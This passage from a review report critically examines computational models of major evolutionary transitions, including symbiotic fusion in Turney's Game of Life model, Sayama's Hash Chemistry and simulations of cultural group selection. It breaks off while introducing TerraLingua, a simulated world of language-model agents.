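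This is strong evidence of what joining can do when the problem suits it. Watson and Pollack call their puzzle, HIFF, "composition-easy" and do not claim that problems in nature have the same structure. HIFF divides into halves that can be solved separately, and the solved halves either fit together perfectly or clash. Few pairs of organisms are likely to combine so simply.

SEAM also leaves out reproduction. It keeps one representative of each kind of entity, and a union that passes the test persists. It climbs seven levels, from single bits to blocks of 128, whereas Bull and Fogarty's two species could join only with each other. But because its entities don't reproduce, none can lose the ability to reproduce alone. A later model by Watson, Palmius and colleagues, in *Can Selfish Symbioses Effect Higher-level Selection?*, instead lets individuals inherit traits that partly control which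 other species they associate with, so the grouping itself can evolve.

### Model-S

Fusion is one of Turney's five conditions for major transitions, and he measured its effect by adding it to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. *Modeling Major Transitions in Evolution with the Game of Life* (Turney, 2019) describes the first version, Model-T, and *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life* describes the revised version, Model-S.

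The organisms are starting patterns for the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. The game runs on a grid of squares that are either live or dead. A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive at the next step. A live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and any other live square dies. The starting pattern determines everything that follows, so Turney treats it as a genome and whatever grows from it as the body.

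The Immigration Game, which Don Woods devised in 1971, turns this into a two-player contest. One player's live squares are red and the other's are blue, and each new live square takes the majority colour of its three live neighbours. In Model-S, the colour that has grown the most by the end wins. The grid's opposite edges are joined so that the patterns cannot avoid each other. Two five-by-five patterns compete on a 30-by-15 grid for 270 steps, and larger patterns get more space and time.

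The population always has 200 members, initially random five-by-five patterns. A pattern's fitness is the share of games it wins when it plays every member twice. For each birth, the program draws two patterns at random, chooses the fitter as the parent, and replaces the least fit member with the child. Turney built the rules for making a child in four layers, each including the ones before it.

| Layer | What it adds | How often |
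|---|---|---|
| 1. Asexual, fixed size | Flips squares between live and dead | Each square with a probability of 1 per cent, and always at least one |
| 2. Asexual, variable size | Adds or removes an outer row or column | 20 per cent of births each; the other 60 per cent flip squares |
| 3. Sexual | Combines part of one parent with part of another | When a mate of the same size shares 80 to 99 per cent of its squares |
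| 4. Symbiotic | Fuses two patterns, or splits one | Fusion in 1 birth in 200, fission in 1 in 100 |

To fuse two patterns, the program rotates each one at random and places them side by side with an empty column between them. From then on it copies, mutates and tests them as one pattern. To split a pattern, it cuts along the emptiest row or column and discards one part. Turney made fission twice as likely as fusion so that fused patterns could not become common simply because the program kept making them.

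### What fusion added

Fitness within the population does not measure progress, because every win is another member's loss and the average is always one half. Turney therefore measured progress by having the 50 fittest patterns of each generation play random patterns with the same size and the same proportion of live squares. A pattern that wins these games does so because of how its squares are arranged.

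He ran each of the four layers 12 times, and each run lasted 20,000 births, or 100 generations. Layer 4 had the highest average fitness over whole runs. The differences were significant between all pairs of layers except 2 and 3, so sex had no detectable effect on average fitness.

He then added two controls. In one, the program shuffled the squares of one partner before each fusion, so that an evolved pattern joined a random one of the same size and density. In the other, it allowed a fusion only if the result was fitter than both partners. The table gives the results for the final generation. The last column compares winners with past winners on a scale with no upper limit.

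| | Average area in squares | Games won against random patterns | Score against past winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 25.0 | 74.3% | 2.7 |
| Layer 2 | 32.8 | 84.6% | 7.7 |
| Layer 3 | 29.5 | 81.0% | 4.4 |
| Layer 4 | 94.1 | 93.6% | 21.6 |
| Layer 4, one partner shuffled | 90.5 | 92.7% | 24.5 |
| Layer 4, both partners must benefit | 91.3 | 94.4% | 23.6 |

The mutual-benefit control shows that very few fusions matter. Ordinary Layer 4 runs averaged 44 fusions, and the whole was fitter than both parts in only 15 per cent of those fusions. The control allowed about five fusions per run and did just as well. Harmful fusions evidently die out without doing much damage, and a few good ones in 20,000 births produce the entire gain.

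The shuffling control supports the idea of symbiosis less strongly. Fusing with an evolved partner helped early on. At generation 30 the normal patterns won 90.3 per cent of their games, compared with 83.7 per cent for the shuffled version. By generation 100 the difference was no longer significant, and over the whole run it narrowly missed significance. Shuffling made a mutually beneficial fusion less likely, at 8 per cent instead of 15, and Turney concludes that the structure of both partners matters. This is true of individual fusions, but lineages that fused with shuffled partners ended up about as fit as those that fused with evolved ones, presumably because later mutations put the extra squares to use.

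The advantage of fusion may therefore come largely from size. A larger pattern can hold more information, and fusion enlarges patterns far faster than adding a row at a time. Turney's first version, Model-T, supports this. The colour with the most live squares at the end won, which favoured patterns that started large. Layer 2 patterns grew to an average of 85 squares without fusion and won 90.9 per cent of their games against random patterns, compared with 93.0 per cent for Layer 4 patterns of 119 squares. That gap was statistically significant but much smaller than the nine points in Model-S, where Layer 2 patterns stayed small. A direct test would compare fused and unfused patterns of the same size, which neither version does.

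Turney also had the fittest patterns from each run of Model-S compete against 29 human-designed patterns, which had an average area of 2,454 squares. Layer 4 won 73 per cent of these games, and the other layers won between 47 and 52 per cent. Almost none of the human patterns had been designed for such a contest. Against one designed to fill space, Layer 4 won 3 per cent of its games.

### Stable objects as cells

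A Game of Life pattern usually settles into scattered objects, called ashes, that stay still, repeat a short cycle or travel across the grid. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer argued that three of the simplest, the block, the blinker and the glider, produce and maintain themselves and their own boundaries, as living cells do. Turney (2021), in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, assumes that this holds for all ashes. He treats each object as a cell, and a pattern that leaves many of them as a multicellular organism.

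Turney let the fittest patterns from the final generation of his earlier runs grow alone and counted the objects they left. Patterns from Layer 4 left 73.1 on average, compared with 13.0, 17.5 and 17.0 for the first three layers. All the Layer 4 patterns together produced 19 kinds of object, while the other layers produced between 7 and 11. Per unit area, the fused patterns left about nine times as many objects as random patterns do. When he shuffled their squares, the average dropped to 7.2, fewer than the much smaller Layer 1 patterns left when intact.

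These counts help explain how fused patterns win, since a colour scores by growing and a pattern that turns into many stable objects keeps its gains. Turney expects the same trend from any effort to breed patterns that win the Immigration Game, with or without his algorithm. He also suggests that variety helps because defeating each kind of object takes a different strategy. Fitness correlated slightly more closely with the number of kinds (0.83) than with area (0.81), but with 48 runs that difference is too small to mean much.

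The comparison with multicellular bodies is weaker. Unlike muscle cells, which descend from cells that once lived alone, blocks and blinkers have no history as separate organisms that later came together. They do not reproduce in Model-S. They are shapes that Game of Life patterns settle into, and they form anew each time the pattern grows. There is also no evidence that different kinds of object do different jobs for the whole.

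### What successful partners share

In another follow-up, *Evolution of Symbiosis in the Game of Life*, Turney (2022) examined the relations between partners inside a fused pattern. He ran the full Model-S 40 times, producing 800,000 patterns. The population started with no fused patterns, but they took over, and the average fused pattern in the final generation had three partners.

Turney then coloured one partner red and the rest blue, much as biologists stain cells, and let the pattern grow for 1,000 steps under rules with two extra colours. Squares that come from the red partner alone are red, those where it led with help from others are orange, and those where it only helped are green. He repeated this for each partner to test three ideas from the biologist Angela Douglas's work on symbiosis.

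- **Management.** A partner is a manager if it produces more orange than green. A pattern counts as managed if it has exactly one manager.
- **Mutualism.** A partner is an insider if it grows more within the union than it would alone, with partial credit for orange and green squares. All partners must be insiders.
- **Interaction.** A partner is an ensemblist if it produces more orange and green together than red. All partners must be ensemblists.

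The three partners in Turney's worked example grew by 3, 50 and 79 squares alone, and were credited with 4.3, 7.0 and 9.3 inside the union. Only the first did better in the union, so the pattern was not mutualistic. A partner cannot leave unless the program happens to split the pattern.

All three properties became more common as fused patterns spread, so Turney asked whether their share among fused patterns also rose. Over 100 generations, the share with interaction rose by about 19 percentage points and the share with management by about 5. The share with mutualism rose by about 2 points, which could be due to chance. All three increases were significant when he counted only generations 50 to 100, a window he chose because the earlier generations were noisy. The mutualism result is the least secure of the three because its significance depends on that choice.

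Interaction clearly increased, but it is less certain why. The number of partners was also rising, and a partner with more neighbours has more chances to make contact with one. Larger patterns might therefore have become more interactive even without selection for interaction. Comparing patterns with the same number of partners would separate the effect of selection from that of partner number.

### What happens outside the game

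The earlier independence of the parts is clearer in Model-S than in most simulations, because two patterns that fuse each belonged to the population and could reproduce before they joined. Their descendants inside the fused pattern reproduce only together, unless fission separates them. The original patterns also stay in the population, and their lineages can go on reproducing alone.

But patterns in Model-S can't lose the ability to reproduce, because they never had it. The program copies any pattern it draws as a parent, however badly that pattern grows. Some patterns do copy themselves within the Game of Life, but Turney found them far too slow for evolutionary experiments. Keeping reproduction outside the game also let him switch each operator on and off cleanly. However, it leaves the mutual dependence that West and colleagues require without a clear meaning in Model-S. The nearest equivalent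 is the insider, which grows better with others than alone, but even an insider could reproduce if the program put it back into the population by itself.

Fused patterns reproduce, and their offspring closely resemble them because the program copies the whole grid of squares with a few changes. Conflict between partners cannot arise, because neither can multiply at the expense of the other and a mutation in either spreads only if the whole pattern wins more games. Turney acknowledges that his model leaves out the difficulty of enforcing cooperation, which was severe in the simulations by Lynch and colleagues.

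The programmer therefore supplied the boundary, reproduction and the fusion mechanism. Evolution determined which fusions survived and how the fused patterns changed afterwards. Fused patterns displaced nearly all the others even though the program split patterns more often than it fused them, so their spread reflects selection.

In Model-S, a fused pattern can fuse again without any new code, unlike the groups in Avida and DISHTINY. Patterns in the 2022 runs had up to five partners. However, a pattern with three partners is just a longer row than a pattern with two, and its later life doesn't depend on which two joined first, so the organism has no nested structure even though its history does.

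Turney also capped the area of patterns, at 120 squares in the first generation rising to 170 in the last, because large patterns take a long time to play. The cap blocked more than half of the fusions the program would otherwise have made. Six patterns of the smallest size, with the gaps between them, need 175 squares, so if the 2022 runs kept the same cap, that may be why they stopped at five patterns.

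One experiment with Model-T raised the cap on pattern area to 10,000 squares and doubled the rate of fusion. The average area reached about 6,500 squares, more than 50 times the average under the lower cap. Early generations took about ten minutes and the last ones more than a day, so all six runs were stopped between generations 39 and 62. The patterns won about 95 per cent of their games against random opponents, only two points more than under the lower cap, although the earlier score was already so high that it left little room for improvement.

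Turney interprets his results as a sign that fusion can sustain open-ended evolution. Evolutionary activity statistics, which track how long successful variants last, had also supported this in Model-T. In the 2022 runs, he converted the share of games won into the average number of games per defeat, which rose roughly linearly from 2 to about 20. The percentages level off because they cannot exceed 100. But a linear trend over 100 generations does not show what would happen over 10,000. It also measures only how well patterns play one game under fixed rules, and a lineage could keep improving at that without producing a new kind of organism.

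## Hash Chemistry and the growth of larger entities

Turney needed a game to score his patterns, but Hiroki Sayama of Binghamton University wanted to score entities of any size without designing a contest for them. In *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution*, Sayama (2018) used a hash function, a standard programming tool that turns any piece of data into a number that looks arbitrary but is always the same for the same data. In his Hash Chemistry models, single elements and collections of elements compete on the same kind of score.

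### The cardinality leap

Sayama points out that if a system has a finite number of possible entities, nothing fitter can appear once evolution finds the best one. He addresses this by letting collections of entities reproduce as wholes. He describes a collection as a multiset, a set in which the same element can occur more than once, as hydrogen does in the water molecule {H, H, O}.

With $n$ types of element, there are $\binom{n+k-1}{k}$ multisets of size $k$. For example, the three types A, B and C give six pairs: AA, AB, AC, BB, BC and CC.

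| Members in the collection | Collections from 3 types | Collections from 1,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 500,500 |
| 3 | 10 | 167,167,000 |
| 4 | 15 | about 42 billion |

There is no largest collection, so the number of possible collections is infinite even though the number of types is finite. This jump from finite to infinite is the cardinality leap, where cardinality means the size of a set. Sayama adds a second leap, from an infinite set whose members can be listed in order to a larger infinite set whose members cannot. But the second leap requires collections with infinitely many members, which no organism or program has.

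The first leap does not depend on combining entities, because a genome of unlimited length also has infinitely many possible sequences, even with only four letters. Programs in Tierra could grow longer too, but Standish found that the longer ones were no more complex. A larger space of possibilities therefore allows more complex entities to evolve but does not ensure that they will.

### Groups of neighbours

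In the original model, particles of 1,000 types drift around a square. For each particle in each step, the program finds the neighbours within a short distance, picks a random group of them, and computes a hash score between 0 and 1 for the group. A group that scores 0.9 has a 10 per cent chance of dying and, where there is plenty of space, almost a 90 per cent chance of being copied in full. About one particle in 100 changes type in each step.

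Because the program picks a new group every time, a particle has to do well in many combinations. If three particles of type 7 lie side by side, the program may test {7}, {7, 7} or {7, 7, 7}, and the scores of these groups are unrelated.

Sayama analysed 50 runs of 2,000 steps in which the population survived. All 1,000 types soon appeared, while the number of different groups that had been copied kept rising into the tens of thousands. According to his fitted curve, the average copied group grew from about 3.4 members at step 100 to 4.3 at step 2,000.

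In his first control, he replaced the hash score with a new random number at every test, and all 100 populations died out. He then raised the average random score to 0.6 to keep populations alive. About three times as many new kinds of group appeared as with the hash function, but their average size stopped growing. The supply of new groups, the most direct effect of the leap, therefore needs no selection, whereas growth in size depended on consistent scores.

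### Sets without space

Groups in the original model exist only while the program tests them. Sayama (2024), in *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System*, made them persist by removing space. The population starts with ten single elements and can grow to 10,000 multisets. The program repeatedly draws two multisets at random, copies the one with the higher score and, once the population is crowded, nearly always deletes the other.

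By step 50 the typical score was about 0.999, the expected best of 1,000 random scores. The best of 500,500 pairs should score about 0.999998, so a lineage that has found the best single element can still improve by getting larger. Over 100 runs, scores kept rising slowly towards 1 until the end, and the average set grew from about one element at step 100 to 5.5 at step 2,000.

Sayama found that a curve without an upper limit fitted this growth better than one with a limit. The curve is logarithmic, and each additional element takes roughly as many steps as the whole run up to that point. If the trend continued, reaching an average of 20 elements would take about 36 million steps.

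It is also unclear how much selection contributed to the growth. In each step, 1 per cent of sets mutate. A mutating set has a 4 per cent chance of losing each element and a 20 per cent chance of doubling its contents, which makes it about 15 per cent larger on average. Without selection, these mutations would enlarge the average set roughly twentyfold in 2,000 steps. The observed growth was slower, presumably because a successful set holds its position until a better one appears. Rising scores show that the sets adapted, but the increase in size is not enough to show that selection favoured larger sets.

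When every copy could contain errors, sets did not grow at all, because large ones could no longer copy themselves accurately. Eigen and Schuster had devised the hypercycle to overcome the same limit. Removing space also had drawbacks, since a single type of set usually dominated the population and sets affected one another only by competing.

### Patterns on a grid

A grid-based version restored interactions between neighbours, but its entities had no identity of their own, and it showed no meaningful adaptation or growth. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) call it an unsuccessful prototype.

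*Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry* (Sayama, 2024) solved this by defining an entity as a connected patch of filled cells, where cells that touch diagonally count as connected. The program picks two filled cells at random, finds their patches, and copies the one with the higher score onto the other's location, with occasional errors. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the patches grew, and some moved or divided in ways that no rule prescribed.

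The average hash score rose at first, then fell as patches became crowded and interfered with one another. A patch could therefore succeed for reasons other than its score, so Sayama distinguishes the score from actual fitness. He uses "complexity" in this model to mean only size.

### Local contests

In the same paper, published in July 2026, Horiguchi and Sayama changed which patches compete and how the program picks a winner. One setting limited the distance between competitors, and the other set how often the program scored the two patches together. In a joint contest, a single hash score for the pair determines the winner, so a patch can beat one rival and lose to another whatever its own score. This allows cycles in which each patch beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers tried 60 combinations of these settings, with 30 runs of 2,000 steps for each.

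Both changes made a population more likely to establish itself. Limiting the distance led to larger patches, especially when joint contests were rare. Variety was greatest when about 40 per cent of contests were joint. When all contests were joint, patches stayed small and simple because none had a lasting advantage to build on. The original setting, with contests across the whole grid and individual scores, usually ended with one type of patch almost everywhere.

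### When sheer size wins

Horiguchi and Sayama also ran the original setting on larger grids for 20,000 steps. The table shows averages over ten runs at each grid width.

| Width of the grid in cells | Average patch size | Largest patch | Runs with runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 0% |
| 300 | 2.6 | 13.9 | 0% |
| 320 | 1,855 | 34,111 | 50% |
| 340 | 3,190 | 53,997 | 70% |
| 400 | 2,657 | 74,601 | 70% |

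On grids up to 300 wide, patches stayed at two or three cells, although new kinds kept appearing. On larger grids, one giant patch often took over, and scores tended to fall as sizes rose. The boundary is not sharp, since in a finer scan 30 per cent of runs produced a giant at a width of 302 but none did at 316. The researchers compare this to nucleation, in which a rare seed starts a crystal.

Giant patches succeed because the program chooses competitors by picking cells, so a patch with more cells enters more contests. Among 1,000 filled cells, a patch of three has a 0.6 per cent chance of taking part in a given contest, while a patch of 300 has a 51 per cent chance. Giant patches also appear to lose few cells when a small patch beats them, because the winner overwrites only an area about its own size.

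This advantage exists on a grid of any width, but the edges of a small grid cut off a growing patch before it can take over. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, giants arose in 29 of 30 runs, even at a width of 200. In every case of runaway growth, the giant filled about 65 per cent of the grid. A higher mutation rate also produced giants on small grids, while a higher cell death rate could prevent them.

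The small patches at widths up to 300 fit poorly with the earlier finding that patches keep growing on a grid of 100 by 100. One possible reason is the hash function. The researchers had to replace the original with a simpler one that runs on graphics processors, and they warn that results depending on its details need caution. The new function combines the types of all the cells in a patch into a single number below 1,024, so patches of the same shape have at most 1,024 different scores, however many cells they have. Two adjoining cells can form four million patterns but have only about 4,000 different scores. This removes much of the cardinality leap and therefore much of the advantage of growing.

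### Is a larger entity a new level?

In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) named Hash Chemistry and DISHTINY as the contributions to two special issues that were most informative about major transitions. They valued the hash function because it can evaluate aggregates as well as individuals, but considered it a limitation that the programmer fixed the scores in advance.

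Selection at a higher level requires evaluating a collection as a whole, but the members of a new individual also help one another. West and colleagues call a trait cooperative if it benefits another individual and evolved at least partly because of that benefit. An element in Hash Chemistry has no trait except its type. It cannot share a resource, send a signal or withhold anything, so it can neither cooperate nor cheat.

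In Hash Chemistry, changing any element gives the whole collection a new score unrelated to the old one. One could argue that this makes the elements as tightly integrated as parts can be, but it also means that successful entities gain nothing by joining other successful ones in particular. Joining two high-scoring sets is no more likely to produce a high score than assembling a set at random, whereas in Watson and Pollack's puzzle two good halves could combine into a better whole.

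For the same reason, collections in Hash Chemistry have no division of labour, although size and specialisation go together in living things. *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* (Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 794 species whose colonies ranged from seven ants to almost 15 million. Several physical castes of worker evolved only in lineages with large colonies, and the statistical analysis supported size as the cause. Large colonies have more tasks to do and can more reliably keep the right proportion of specialists for each. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* reports a similar effect on reproduction. Size had this effect on ants that were already parts of colonies with different jobs to do, whereas a collection in Hash Chemistry has no jobs to divide, however large it is.

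*The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) makes a related criticism of another simple model, whose genomes became steadily more complex while the agents' behaviour remained unimpressive. Taylor attributes this partly to genes with fixed meanings, which can produce more of the same but cannot open up new possibilities. By this standard, Hash Chemistry also explores a space that its programmer laid out. A set of ten elements, like a single element, can only be copied or deleted.

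### The four questions

In the original model, any particle can always reproduce alone, because the program may select it by itself. Elements in the non-spatial model lose this ability, but only because the program is written to copy whole sets and has no way to release an element. Sets also grow only by doubling their own contents and then mutating, much as a genome grows by gene duplication, so independent lineages never unite. On the grid, a cell left on its own still counts as an entity and can compete.

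Whether collections reproduce also depends on the version. Sets in the non-spatial model copy exactly. In the 2026 grid simulations, each cell has a 0.3 per cent chance of dying or changing type whenever the program copies its patch, so a patch of three cells copies perfectly about 99 times in 100, but a patch of 1,000 does so at most five times in 100. A giant of 26,000 cells, typical of a 200-wide grid with joined edges, would differ from its parent in about 78 places. The offspring would look much the same but have an unrelated score, so selection could not preserve whatever had made the parent score well. Such a giant also covers about two-thirds of the grid and leaves no room for another of its size, which is close to Ackley's extreme case of a population with a single member.

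Horiguchi and Sayama suggest that the giants' control of space may resemble the way larger organisms gained control of more resources in the major transitions, but they leave open whether the two are alike in any essential way. Selection cannot act at the new level without a population of giants that differ in inherited ways.

In every version, the programmer supplied the scores, the copying and the definition of an entity. In the non-spatial version, the programmer also supplied the doubling of sets. Evolution determined which collections spread and, within the limits of those rules, how large they became.

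No version of Hash Chemistry adds a further level of organization. In the non-spatial model, nothing records whether a set of six elements was once a set of three, and a patch on the grid is made of cells, with no smaller patches as parts. Sayama raised the possibility of multisets whose members are themselves multisets, and said that the effects on evolution were far from obvious.

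## Simulated transitions in human societies

An element in Hash Chemistry can pass on only its type. People pass on what they have learned as well as their genes, so human evolution has a second medium of heredity. Simulated societies might therefore meet either half of the definition of a major transition, by producing larger units that reproduce as wholes or a new medium of heredity that keeps producing new things.

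### How culture evolves

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (Borg, Buskell and colleagues, 2022) defines culture as information that individuals pass on through social learning. Culture varies because people invent things, combine them and copy them imperfectly. Some variants spread because they help their holders survive. For example, communities that eat cassava have developed ways to remove its cyanide, although it is far from obvious why the steps work. Others spread simply because people readily adopt them.

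A person can learn from any number of cultural "parents", including friends and strangers, and can change a habit several times in one life. One objection is that people copy too inaccurately for culture to evolve as genes do. Borg and colleagues reply that the first replicating molecules also copied badly, and that accurate copying itself evolved. Institutions can also preserve a practice even when individuals copy it poorly.

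### Human culture as a second example

Researchers who want to build an open-ended system usually have one example to learn from, the evolution of life. Borg and colleagues propose human culture as a second. They add that human culture became open-ended fairly recently, so fossils, tools and genes may show how the change happened.

They call cultural evolution bounded when a species has little ability to change, keep or pass on traits, and so explores only a small range of them. Chimpanzees fish for termites with blades of grass and scoop algae with branches. According to the theory of the "zone of latent solutions", which team member Claudio Tennie helped to develop, each ape largely reinvents these techniques. Other apes may draw its attention to the right place or object, but the technique comes from a repertoire that any able-bodied ape has. Without copying the technique itself, apes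 cannot build on one another's improvements and get beyond that repertoire.

Human traditions grow wider when people start new ones and taller when people build on old ones. Borg and colleagues imagine one group that hits fish with rocks and another that hits them with sticks. The first might tie fibres to its rocks to recover them, then join the fibres into a net. The second might sharpen its sticks, then lengthen them into spears. Early on, a fisher could easily switch methods, but a net does not lead to a spear-thrower. People can also combine traditions, as in a car, which uses wheels and the energy of burning fuel.

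Borg and colleagues attribute the change mainly to copying know-how, helped by language and teaching. Better learners built up a richer store of knowledge, which favoured still better learners. Borg and colleagues date this process to the last few hundred thousand years, or to the last few million if it began with stone tools. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, also consider open-ended culture unique to humans.

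The comparison with apes is the most useful part of the argument because it includes a lineage that did not make the change, which Turney's fifteen cases lacked. The boundary is less sharp than the theory suggests, since some experiments have found limited cumulative culture in apes, mostly in highly structured settings. Human culture is also not an independent second example of open-ended evolution, because it depends on brains that genes build and began in a system that was already open-ended.

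In this report's terms, Borg and colleagues describe a new medium of heredity. They do not claim that societies became individuals. They follow theorists who hold that a transition may change how evolution works without adding a level of selection.

### War and the spread of states

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tests the idea that warfare between societies produced the institutions that large states need. The simulation covers Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500 on a map of squares 100 kilometres wide. At first, each square with farming holds one independent community.

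Communities can acquire institutions, such as a bureaucracy, that help large societies hold together. These take resources to maintain, so the model makes them easier to lose than to gain. Neighbouring societies fight, and a larger society with more institutions is more likely to win. The winner annexes land and may impose its institutions on the people there. Rugged terrain helps defenders. Large societies can also break up, but institutions make this less likely.

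Military technology such as chariots and cavalry starts near the Eurasian steppe and spreads from there. It makes war more intense, so societies more often replace others' institutions with their own. Large states should therefore appear first on open farmland near the steppe, and later or less often in mountains and distant regions.

The model explained 65 per cent of the variance in where and when large states existed, but only 16 per cent when Turchin and colleagues left out the spread of military technology. This strongly supports the idea that the geography of horse warfare matters. It is weaker evidence that states needed war at all, since societies still fight in the reduced model. Turchin and colleagues also took the steppe origin of the technology from history as an input, so the model predicts the distribution of states but not of cavalry.

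The same team later published a statistical study that does not depend on the simulation's rules. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) found that large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was closer. But distance from the steppe is only a stand-in for the intensity of warfare, and it may also reflect trade or migration.

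A single square in the simulation already counts as a society that can fight, annex land and impose its institutions, so the states are larger versions of a unit that was there from the start. Conquest joins squares much as Turney's fusion command joins patterns, and a state of 50 squares follows the same rules as a state of two.

### Institutions before armies

In *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, Powers and Lehmann (2013) asked whether large cooperative groups could form without war. Their population lives on 50 patches of land, each able to support about 20 people at first. Everyone begins as an "asocial" who takes no part in joint projects. Mutation can turn a child into a cooperator, who contributes to a common fund, or a defector, who joins the group but contributes nothing.

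The group spends part of its fund on technology such as irrigation, which lets the land feed more members, and the rest on punishing defectors. Each person has an inherited preference for the share $h$ that should go to technology, and the group adopts the average. If each of $n_c$ cooperators produces an amount $B$ at a personal cost $C$, and there are $n_d$ defectors, then cooperators do better than defectors when

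$$(1-h)\,B\,\frac{n_c}{n_d} > C$$

With the main simulations' values of $B = 0.9$ and $C = 0.1$, a group that spends 15 per cent of its fund on punishment lets cooperators do better than defectors as long as they make up more than about 43 per cent of the members. If the group spends only 1 per cent, cooperators need to make up about 92 per cent, so a few new defectors can start a collapse.

Cooperation collapsed when everybody lived in one group. All members shared the effects of the group's rules, so a person with a better preference about those rules gained no advantage over the others. Preferences drifted by mutation until the group put almost nothing into punishment. Defectors then replaced cooperators, and asocials replaced defectors because the defectors were still contributing to a useless institution.

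With 50 patches, groups differed in their rules. Groups with good rules fed more people and sent out more migrants, who took their preferences with them. Spending on technology settled at 80 to 90 per cent of the fund. The number of people a patch could support rose from 20 to about 200, and groups reached 1,000 when Powers and Lehmann raised the maximum benefit of technology tenfold. Once cooperators exceeded 95 per cent of the population, they stayed above that level in every run.

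*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that real societies have repeatedly shrunk and lost complexity, although increases seem to have been more common. The model could hardly show such reversals, because its technology never fails and its climate never changes.

Powers and Lehmann gave their simulated groups a punishment system and a technology that feeds more people, then showed that the willingness to contribute to both can evolve. The groups had to start small. Cooperators could not reliably establish themselves in a large group of asocials, though they could maintain cooperation in a group that had grown from 20 to 1,000.

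### The rise of leaders

Powers and Lehmann next modeled why people would accept a leader who takes more than a fair share, in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (2014). Each person inherits a preference for living with or without a leader, and the program picks the leader at random from those who want one. Groups try to produce a surplus, for example by building a canal. The probability of success is $e^{-\gamma n}$, where $n$ is the group size and $\gamma$ measures how quickly coordination becomes harder as the group grows.

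| People in the group | With a leader ($\gamma = 0.01$) | No leader, coordination hard ($\gamma = 0.1$) | No leader, coordination easier ($\gamma = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 14% | 67% |
| 40 | 67% | 2% | 45% |
| 80 | 45% | 0.03% | 20% |

The preference for leaders spread when leaderless groups struggled to coordinate. Leaderless groups had stabilised at around 40 people, while groups with leaders grew to as many as 80. When coordination was easier, people did better without a leader because they kept the whole surplus. The result therefore depends on the size of the leader's advantage, which is an assumption of the model.

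In the model, leaders use their share of the surplus to have more children, and followers can move away if the leader takes too much. When migrating carried no risk, leaders evolved to share most of the surplus. When one migrant in five died, leaders took a larger share and followers tolerated it. Population growth also made hierarchy hard to reverse, because a large group with a leader crowded out anyone on the same land who tried to live without one. If the surplus could support only a few extra people, hierarchy appeared but did not last.

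Powers and Lehmann see the same pattern in history. Early states in Peru arose in narrow valleys that were hard to leave, while states arose less readily in the Amazon basin, which had plenty of open farmland. In Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm says that researchers have good descriptions of societies before and after the transition to hierarchy, but none from during it.

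This model resembles a biological transition more than the others do because the leader has extra children, which concentrates reproduction in one member. But followers still have children, and nothing in the model could make them sterile. Leadership may stay in one family for generations without the group itself becoming able to reproduce.

### The dispute over cultural group selection

Cultural group selection is the spread of practices because the groups that have them do better than other groups. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the mathematical study of history, theories of social complexity in that field rest largely on selection at several levels, with war as a main driver. In the simulation by Turchin and colleagues, a conquered community can take on its conqueror's institutions while most of its people survive, so culture can change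 much faster than genes.

Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2019), in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, describe a continuing controversy over whether individual self-interest can explain human cooperation without group selection. Many models that rely on group selection include people who punish cheats even though doing so leaves them worse off. Others benefit from the punishment without making that sacrifice, so punishers should disappear unless they mainly help relatives or belong to groups that win wars. Powers and Lehmann argued in 2013 that there is little evidence of such self-sacrifice outside laboratory games. Punishers could profit from their role. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught people overusing common land could demand money and sake from them, and in Spanish irrigation systems, farmers who acted as monitors kept a third of each fine.

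Their simulation supports this criticism only in part. Cooperation evolved in it without war, group extinction or group splitting. Even when children scattered at random over all the patches, so that neighbours were not relatives, cooperators in patches that began with fewer than 17 people could become established because cooperating benefited them. But cooperation failed when there was only one group, because it depended on differences between groups. The rules spread because successful groups produced more people. Groups in the simulation act as good or bad environments for their members but do not produce other groups. This is the first kind of group selection distinguished in Michod's work.

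A defender of group selection could therefore accept everything in the 2013 model. The simulation by Turchin and colleagues, however, cannot show whether self-interest would have been enough, because its smallest unit is a whole community, with no individuals who could gain or lose by supporting an institution.

Another criticism, from Nejad Kourki, is that societies do not reproduce. Borg and colleagues cite Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood, who hold that cultural groups are already a new kind of evolutionary individual and that cultural selection now shapes human change far more than biological selection does. The second claim could be true without the first, because a practice can spread through conquest, migration or imitation even if no group has offspring. Borg and colleagues' argument does not require groups to be individuals.

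In *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann emphasize people's ability to negotiate rules. They propose that by creating their own rules, humans escaped the conditions their environment imposed. The 2013 model represents only a small part of this ability, because its groups choose a single number and cannot invent a new kind of rule.

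### Agents that start with human culture

Agents run by large language models can write new rules. *TerraLingua (2026)*, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world of such agents and concludes that this world supports open-ended cultural evolution.

Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they must find food. They live for at most 100 steps and can spend energy to produce offspring, which inherit a slightly altered list of personality traits. They can also leave texts, called artifacts, which others can read, edit or destroy and which can outlast their writers. The agents' language model never changes, so anything that accumulates must do so in the texts.

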